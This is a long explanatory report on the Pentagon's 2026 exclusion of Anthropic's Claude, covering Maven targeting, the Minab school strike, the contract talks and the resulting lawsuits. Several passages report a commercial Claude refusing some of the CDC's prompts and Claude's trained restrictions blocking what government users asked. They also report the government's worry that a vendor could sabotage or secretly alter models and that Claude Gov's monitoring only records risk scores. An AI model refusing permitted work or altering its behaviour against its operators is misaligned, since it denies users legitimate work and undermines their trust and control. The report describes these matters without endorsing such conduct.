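Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes. That seems to conflict with Michael's complaint that the Pentagon could not simply switch on a different supplier. Both can be right if the article's figure applies to a replacement that is already approved and hosted in the same cloud. Getting a model approved, connecting it to military software, testing it and retraining the people who rely on the old one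 take much longer. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase out Claude.

### Whether approval now takes under three months

Approval time has reportedly fallen from 18 months or longer to under three months, but Reuters attributed those figures to "newer AI entrants", not the Pentagon.

Those suppliers were probably small defence companies. Three weeks earlier, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Federal Times, 2026) described generals and investors suddenly calling start-ups such as Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI. The American Bazaar's version of the story quotes Smack's chief executive, Andrew Markoff, recalling that military customers asked to talk about "how we can move faster". A sentence in that version about the military's growing interest in start-ups also appears almost word for word in Reuters' May report, just before the claim about approval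 times.

Such companies know how long they waited, but they also have an interest in seeming ready to deploy, and a few quick approvals do not establish a general rule. It is also unclear what they were counting. Reuters wrote of "incorporating them onto secret and top-secret data levels", which could mean a full authorisation or installing software on a cloud that DISA had already approved. A wait of under three months is much easier to believe for an installation. Some companies, including Second Front, specialise in helping technology firms meet the requirements for secure Pentagon networks.

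The old figure of 18 months is plausible, since software approvals took "months or years" in April 2025, according to Waterman (2025), in *Acting Pentagon CIO signing new faster cyber rules contractors*. That month Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, announced a fast track that would use AI tools to speed up approvals. The push for speed therefore began well before the break with Anthropic, although the break may have made it more urgent.

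ChatGPT's route onto GenAI.mil was slower, even though that platform handles only unclassified work. The Pentagon and OpenAI agreed in early February 2026 to add ChatGPT, according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026). It arrived nearly seven months later, on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) called "months of security testing". The platform's size may explain some of the delay, since a start-up serving one command has a simpler job. But the case shows that three months was not the norm across the department.

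In the autumn, officials were still trying to speed up security clearances and software approvals. In September the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, announced a trial of a new kind of contract meant to get start-ups their clearances faster, according to *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026). Waiting for clearances can delay a small company even when its software is ready, because its staff cannot work on a classified system without them. On 23 October the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which is meant to speed up its software approvals. The Army plans to use frontier models for some of the security testing, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026).

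### Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle

The Pentagon could already buy classified computing from all three companies under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract it awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. The contract has a shared ceiling of $9 billion and covers unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work, with military offices placing orders under it. In its May release, the Pentagon did not say whether the new AI work would use this contract.

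The War Department wrote that all eight companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at both IL6 and IL7. "Resources" could mean engineers, computing equipment or money. This is a substantial new commitment for a model company with no presence on a classified network, but it is less clear what changes for a company that already runs classified clouds.

**Microsoft** runs Azure Government Secret, which has an IL6 authorisation and a direct connection to SIPRNet. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes three regions more than 500 miles apart, so that a disaster in one should not stop the service, and says that cleared US citizens operate it. It also calls the service the "first and only" classified cloud authorised at the highest settings for confidentiality and integrity. That claim looks out of date, since DISA's 2025 guide bases IL6 in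 general on those settings.

Microsoft also has a Top Secret cloud, and in 2024 it disclosed that it had put GPT-4, an OpenAI model, into an isolated Top Secret cloud for US intelligence agencies. Claude was therefore not the first frontier model in an American classified system, although it was the only one in the military's classified systems in early 2026. The Pentagon's release does not list the models Microsoft will host under the May agreement. The clearest addition in that agreement is the lawful-use commitment that Michael described.

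The May agreement is separate from a much larger Microsoft purchase that the Pentagon announced on 28 May. The Department of War's *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) describes a five-year agreement for Microsoft 365, cloud subscriptions and software licences. The department awarded it to Dell Federal Systems, which resells Microsoft's products. It is a blanket purchase agreement, which sets terms in advance so that offices can order as they need. Orders over the five years are estimated at about $9.7 billion.

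That purchase, as the department described it, is mostly ordinary office and communications software. It overlaps somewhat with AI, because the department expects the cloud subscriptions to speed up "combat-critical AI and data analytics" and mentions licences for classified systems. An office might therefore pay for some of an AI project's computing through Dell. But the announcement does not mention the May agreement or a lawful-use clause, and it would be a mistake to count the $9.7 billion as the price of Microsoft's AI deal.

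**Amazon** has been in this business the longest of the three. It built a Top Secret cloud for the intelligence agencies under a contract it won from the CIA in 2013. AWS lists its Secret Region as authorised at IL6, and its GovCloud, which is for unclassified government work, at IL4 and IL5.

Amazon's cloud also gave the military access to Claude for Secret work. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, in an IL6 environment hosted by Amazon. When Amazon signed its May 2026 agreement to put AI on classified networks, the Pentagon was removing Claude, which Amazon already hosted there. The Pentagon did not specify which models would replace Claude on Amazon's cloud.

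Amazon expanded its classified business further in June, when it launched a Secret cloud for industry's own classified work and offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026). Neither appears to be part of the May agreement. Credits can help a cloud company compete for this work by making it cheap for an agency to start using its cloud, with the company earning the money back later. They can also lead to the vendor lock that the Pentagon wants to avoid.

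**Oracle** published the most about its agreement, which is to deploy "Oracle's advanced AI capabilities" on classified networks "for lawful use". That wording leaves out both the Pentagon's "operational" and the broader "any". Oracle has 10 cloud regions for the US government and its customers, which together cover every grade from IL2 to Top Secret and special access programmes.

Oracle presented itself mainly as a host, despite the reference to its AI. It promised that the department could "build, deploy, and scale any model", and offered AI features inside its business software. Its announcement quoted Michael, who described the agreement as providing "secure, high-performance infrastructure". Oracle named no model, contract or price. It already had clouds at these levels, so the agreement looks like permission to sell more computing for AI, together with a commitment on lawful use.

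A lawful-use commitment from a host also gives the Pentagon less than one from a model company. Cloud companies have their own usage policies, and a host that accepts the clause gives up the right to forbid a lawful military project on its machines. But it cannot promise that another company's model will carry out a request, because the refusals come from the model. For example, when OpenAI's model runs on Microsoft's cloud, the Pentagon needs both companies to accept the use. DISA makes the main contractor responsible for its subcontractors' security, but does not specify in its guides whose usage policy applies, which depends on the unpublished contracts.

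## AI in the Venezuela raid and the Iran war

Most of what the public knows about the US military's use of frontier models on classified networks concerns Claude, the only one it had there until early 2026. Press reports connect Claude to the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro and to the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. The reports rely heavily on anonymous officials. Anthropic will not discuss particular operations, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has spoken only in general terms about its AI tools.

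### How Maven works

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018, and Palantir took over the work. It led to the Maven Smart System, usually called Maven, which puts intelligence from many sources on one map and lets users plan strikes from it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a detailed account.

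Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. The system can combine satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Before Maven, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

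A strike planned in Maven might go as follows. A computer-vision model, which recognises objects in images, finds a possible target in a drone feed and puts a yellow box around it. An analyst checks the label. A user then selects the target, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other forces that could hit it, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

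Maven does not need a language model to combine data or assess damage. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) points out that the parts of the system that do this are older than Claude. Palantir added language models through a separate layer, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English, upload documents for analysis, and build assistants with access to military data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. They help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more limited use, in which Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents.

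Defense One, drawing on reporting by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, concludes that Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps the other parts of Maven work together. The New York Times (2026) also reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Claude could still influence the choice of target indirectly, for example by summarising an intelligence file for an officer and leaving out the one report that mentions children.

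People review and approve targets at several points. In Joshi's account, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, together with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units. A three-star commander usually approves a target, or someone higher if it is sensitive, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list, may have been mistaken* (2026). If a target was chosen well in advance, reviewers check it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti. These rules apply whether software or an analyst proposed the target.

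Maven's known benefits are mostly faster targeting and smaller staffs. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. An unnamed official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it gives support only the claim about speed and don't measure how often a team of 20 working at that pace approves the wrong target.

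The Pentagon has committed to Maven for the long term. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a "program of record", with its own place in the budget. The department has requested $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 for Maven and a related battle-management system. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claims about its growth.

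### Claude and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US special operations forces raided Caracas and captured Maduro and his wife. Venezuela's defence ministry said the raid killed 83 people, according to a Guardian report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) repeats the claim but adds that the news agency could not immediately verify it. Two sources also told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation.

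Claude's role in the raid is unclear, according to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* and the Guardian. The model might have summarised intelligence reports, translated documents or done something closer to the fighting. CSIS refers to "an unspecified Palantir system", so it isn't certain that the military used Claude through Maven. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fox News that the company could not comment on whether Claude "was used for any specific operation, classified or otherwise".

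Some coverage suggested that the raid had broken Anthropic's rules. Straight Arrow News noted that the company's usage policy bars customers from using its products to facilitate violence. Anthropic told Fox News that all users, including governments, had to comply with its policies, but its statement did not accuse the Pentagon of a breach. Whether there was one depends on what Claude did and on the terms Anthropic had agreed with the Pentagon. Anthropic later refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, but neither would obviously rule out help with a raid abroad that people planned and commanded.

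Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid, which worsened Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage restrictions. A senior administration official told Axios that the question "caused real concerns" because it suggested that Anthropic "might not approve" if it had been. The official said the Pentagon had to re-evaluate its partnership with any company that would jeopardise an operation's success.

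Anthropic denies that it meant to signal disapproval of any specific operation, according to Scientific American. But *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the company raised concerns about how the military had used its model, which is closer to the official's version.

Anthropic's account is plausible, because the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had few other ways to learn how the military was using Claude. Officials who had just carried out a secret raid also had some reason to wonder why a supplier wanted to know. The exact wording of the exchange would probably show which reading is fairer.

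### Claude and Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The order gave agencies six months to comply, and Central Command kept using the model. The command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026).

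"Target identification" could mean finding a new target, looking up a known one, or gathering the documents about it. The Washington Post gives more detail about Maven as a whole. During the planning, Maven suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also helped evaluate strikes afterwards. Two people familiar with the system said that combining Maven and Claude was turning "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations", but their description doesn't separate Claude's contribution from that of the rest of the software.

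The system suggested hundreds of targets, according to the Post's reporting as relayed by The Decoder. A later Decoder article says Claude itself suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. That account is doubtful, since 1,000 is also the number of targets the military struck that day, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

By 5 March the United States had hit more than 2,000 targets, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. By 11 March the total was 5,500. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets hit on the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven.

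The first day's total is a poor measure of what AI contributed. The Israeli military has said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites beforehand, and the United States had been drawing up targets for a war with Iran for decades. After the first day, the average fell to about 400 targets a day. AI may have mattered more in that period, when staff had to find targets, match weapons to them and check results during the war.

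Cooper said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Craig Jones, a Newcastle University lecturer who has written about military lawyers, told Fortune (2026) that AI had shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it. This weakens Cooper's assurance, because a commander who has a minute for each target still makes the final decision but is less likely to notice when a target is wrong.

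### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists at least 157 people killed, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

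The count of 157 dead is probably the safest, since it appears to be the UN's revised figure, though it may still change. Earlier and Iranian counts are higher. In March the chair of the UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported more than 168 dead, most of them girls at the school (UN News, 2026). Iranian officials reported at least 175 dead, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on the published lists of victims with those on body bags and caskets.

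The evidence that the United States hit the school is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base next door, and Just Security notes that no other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. American forces were attacking the base, which belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once included the school building. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Yet a wall had separated the school from the base since at least 2016, and the school had its own website, according to Air Force Times.

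Later reports suggest that the military had chances to catch the mistake. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, but others missed the analyst's note, partly because military systems did not share data. In July, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders had also received database warnings that information about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. His sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war. The alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

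The two reports are compatible. Someone saw that the site had changed, the observation did not reach the people choosing targets, and commanders then approved the strike despite a warning that their information was old. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

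The Pentagon has kept its own findings from the public. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the school. An investigating officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, but the command held on to it. As of early July, nobody had ordered the in-depth intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. One US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and was taking time because the failures went back years.

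In May Cooper promised to release the results, Chiacu reported. That month he also told Congress that the school was on an "active IRGC [Revolutionary Guards] cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an openly partisan account. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since.

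### Whether AI contributed to the school strike

The reporting links the school more closely to Maven than to Claude. The Washington Post wrote that Maven identified targets for the campaign as a whole. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site itself.

Albergotti cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the Iran school bombing on the human analysts who build target lists long before a war. A former senior defence official warned in The Washington Post against assuming that AI was involved, and expected that the school was already on a list. *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (Baker, 2026) argues that language models had nothing to do with the targeting.

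These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven draws on the military's existing databases, so it can recommend a site that an analyst listed many years ago. In that case, people would have made the original mistake and the software would have repeated it, perhaps ranking the site higher. However, The Washington Post could not establish whether the school was among the hundreds of locations that planners added in the weeks before the attack, or who approved it.

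There is less public evidence on Claude's role. Investigators looked at whether AI was involved, according to The New York Times, but their conclusions remain unpublished. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, The Intercept reported. A company that cannot see its customer's prompts would not be expected to know, so his answer is not evidence either way. Baker's denial goes further than the known facts allow, because Claude could have summarised material about the site without helping to list it.

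David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is very likely right, given the approval rules, but it is still unclear how much the software shaped what that person saw. More than 120 House Democrats tried to find out in March, when they asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school and whether a human had verified the target.

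Military records could settle most of these questions. The target database should show when someone first entered the site and who last checked it. Maven's logs, if the military kept them, could show whether the system proposed the site, how highly it ranked it, and what warnings appeared. Claude's prompts and answers would show whether it had summarised anything about the school and what it left out. Approval records might show who signed and how long they had to decide. If analysts listed the building before the wall went up and an officer overrode a warning about the listing's age, Maven's part was probably small. If reviewers approved the site mainly because Maven had ranked it highly, the software mattered a good deal, even with a human signature on the order.

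Opinio Juris calls it too narrow to ask whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target, because AI is only one part of a larger system of people, data and procedures. That is a good reason not to blame the software alone, but the question is still worth asking because different causes need different remedies. Outdated records call for better data and regular checks, while reviewers who trust a ranking too much need more time and a reason to disagree with it.

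### Evidence on accuracy and on trusting the machine

People who work with automated systems sometimes accept the output without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) raises it as a danger of systems like Maven. Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI for warfighting, told Albergotti that there would be a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Haste could cause this failure as well as a different one described in CNN's account of the school strike, in which commanders went ahead even though software had warned them.

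Evidence on accuracy is harder to find than evidence on speed. In July Warren was still asking the Pentagon whether it used AI at any stage of target selection and how it validated the results. The 10 percent false positive rate that appears in discussions of the Iran war, including in Responsible Statecraft, is for Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to pick out alleged militants in Gaza. Lavender is different software with a different purpose, so the figure is very weak evidence about Maven.

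*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published with the monitoring group Airwars, is more relevant. It found no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Its main example is the October 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, who lost an arm, said he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

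In that case Maven appears to have worked as intended, since there really was a vehicle. Computer vision could not show the commander who was inside, and humans decided to treat the vehicle as a threat. But without the detection there might have been no attack, so it is hard to blame the error entirely on either the software or the humans.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, also examined early uses of AI in Somalia and again found no evidence of reduced harm. His findings count against confident claims that AI makes war more precise. They don't show that AI caused the rise in civilian deaths, because the number of strikes, the kind of fighting and the rules for opening fire can all change over the same period. They also cover Maven only before it had language models.

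Outsiders can rarely compare strikes that used AI with those that did not, because the military seldom says which strikes used AI. According to Airwars, the military first publicly connected Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, when a Central Command official said computer vision had helped find targets in Iraq and Syria.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake in Minab, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of a system set up to look for changes at a site. But if Bloomberg's report is right, the system the military was using recommended the site. That possibility fits better with the analysis in Lawfare, according to which AI can magnify old sources of error because a system working from bad data produces bad results faster and in greater numbers.

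Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These checks could catch another error like the one at Minab if they compare old target records with recent images and public websites. They will help less if commanders in a hurry can still bypass their warnings.

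## Anthropic's refusal and its exclusion

President Trump ordered a stop to the use of Claude on 27 February, after about five months of talks over Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, and both sides submitted emails, memoranda and sworn statements to the judges. The government did not dispute most of the facts that follow, but that does not quite confirm them, and many come from declarations by Anthropic's own executives.

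### Claude Gov and its usage policy

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's family of models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. Commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), and the company trained Claude Gov to handle it better.

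Anthropic also supervised Claude Gov less than commercial Claude, which runs alongside software that looks for activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. The equivalent software on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the software cannot block an answer.

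The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026, the version for Pentagon work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using an ordinary commercial Anthropic model rather than a government version, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Government lawyers later repeatedly cited the refusals as a reason to distrust the company. The California court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the fix.

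The Pentagon showed no such distrust in 2025. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting the Top Secret facility clearance that lets a company support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation for Impact Levels 4 and 5, and in August Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon had not objected to the two prohibitions when it began using Claude Gov, and that officials had called Claude "far and away the best" model. Hegseth was still praising Claude three days before the ban.

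### The talks over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic dates the demand for "all lawful uses" to September 2025, when the talks about GenAI.mil began. The term was also to cover the department's contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei and Michael negotiated by email from early December to early March, exchanging draft contract language. Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each prohibition.

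He objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because he thought it was not yet reliable enough. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas described a possible use in which Claude would identify an object as a military target, decide that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launch the strike. Anthropic argued that an error could kill American troops or civilians.

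Anthropic's main complaint about surveillance was that the law was out of date, so a promise to obey the law would not address it. For example, a model could process the records of millions of people, while an analyst reading by hand can follow only a few.

Amodei's tone depended on the audience. In an email to Michael on 15 January, he presented the limits as technical advice, offered "with tremendous respect and deference" for the department's expertise. That month he also published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The email and the essay are consistent, but an official who read both could reasonably conclude that better test results would not resolve the dispute. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

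Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the prohibitions would have restricted it little in the short run, and Anthropic could fairly ask why the Pentagon needed them removed. The Pentagon's best answer is probably that its intentions could change. If it faced an enemy with autonomous weapons, it might want its own, and it would not want to renegotiate a contract first.

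The private talks stayed cordial, but the dispute had reached the press. News stories in January and February set out both positions, citing "people familiar with the matter". They also quoted Hegseth, who said of the talks with Anthropic that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei discussed the dispute with The New York Times on 12 February. In their emails, both negotiators worried about the "noise", and Amodei complained about public statements by "senior administration officials". The Pentagon later held the publicity against Anthropic, although its own side had contributed to it.

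### The ultimatum and the ban

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave the detailed account of the meeting, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said he would love to work with the company. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

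Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

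These two threats are hard to reconcile. A military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and that dependence makes the distrust more serious. But if Hegseth feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models, forcing the company to keep supplying them would have been a strange remedy. The threats make more sense as bargaining, since either one would have hurt Anthropic badly.

Amodei responded publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He wrote that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations", but that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

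At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition.

Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed the department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also wrote that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

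Read literally, that last order would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which both do business with the military. Anthropic disclosed to the appeals court that each company owns at least 10% of its stock. The government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to issue the order, but he did not withdraw it, and law firms were soon advising defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

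OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude the same day, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

### The two designations

Hegseth announced the designation before his department had completed the paperwork. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March. On 3 March the department's chief information officer and its under secretary for acquisition and sustainment jointly recommended designating Anthropic, and Hegseth signed. Anthropic received two notices on 4 March, each under a different law.

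10 U.S.C. § 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act, applies to a wider range of government information technology and covers risk from "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. A Section 4713 designation can also lead to a review by an interagency council, which could extend the exclusion across the federal government.

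Anthropic argued that Congress had passed the 2018 act with foreign companies in mind, namely Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei and ZTE. It knew of no earlier designation under Section 4713. In August the California court struck down the Section 3252 designation, and in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the one under Section 4713.

Under Section 4713, the secretary normally must send the company the recommendation and the reasons for it, then allow 30 days for a reply before deciding. An exception lets him act first when there is an urgent national security interest. Hegseth invoked this exception in a single sentence that did not explain the urgency. Anthropic first saw the reasons on 19 March, after it had sued.

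Hegseth had also ordered Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. That part is understandable, because a military at war cannot remove a tool overnight without some danger to its operations. But if the Pentagon could accept the risk for six months, it could probably have waited 30 days for a reply.

Michael wrote in his memorandum that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an "unacceptable national security threat". He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it claimed a role in approving operations. He accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations and of growing hostile in the press. He also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

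Michael's final point very likely refers to Anthropic's question to Palantir about the Venezuela raid. He did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

The D.C. Circuit gave this episode more weight, describing a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in the operation. But Michael had written that the existing terms "clearly permitted" this use. If he was right, the Pentagon had little reason to doubt what its contract allowed, and the episode mattered mainly for what it suggested about Anthropic's attitude.

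The government also relied in court on a leaked staff memo in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of "safety theater". But the news article about the memo is dated 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, so the memo can hardly have influenced the decision.

The talks continued after the designation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The notices reached Anthropic later that day. Two days later Michael publicly denied that there were any negotiations, and a week after that he said there was "no chance", according to *When the court said Orwellian the Pentagon Anthropic ruling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

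Michael may have hoped that a quick deal would let Hegseth withdraw the designation. That would explain the email, but it would also weaken the case for calling Anthropic a threat, because a company willing to sabotage its models would not become safe by signing a contract.

The department's chief information officer then ordered every part of the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. The California court dates this order to 5 March, while Anthropic dates it to 6 March. The Pentagon also cancelled the company's July 2025 agreement.

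### Whether the limits amounted to a veto

Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic sought "an operational veto". He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government never produced evidence that Anthropic could do this. Anthropic could neither observe nor change a deployed model, so it could rely only on the customer's promise to follow its usage policy.

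In April the appeals judges asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic replied that it could influence them only before the Pentagon put them into operation. Government lawyers in California later turned to that earlier stage, arguing that the company might secretly alter a future model to reflect its moral views. The Pentagon has some protection against this because it tests each new model and decides when to install it. Anthropic also pointed out that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the contract. This is a good argument against the sabotage charge, but it does not show that the models will do everything the military asks.

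The D.C. Circuit focused on that problem. Anthropic both trains restrictions into Claude and writes them into contracts. It has blocked Claude from helping with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and it trains Claude to follow written principles that it calls a constitution. The judges wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Katsas had raised the worry at the May hearing, saying "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

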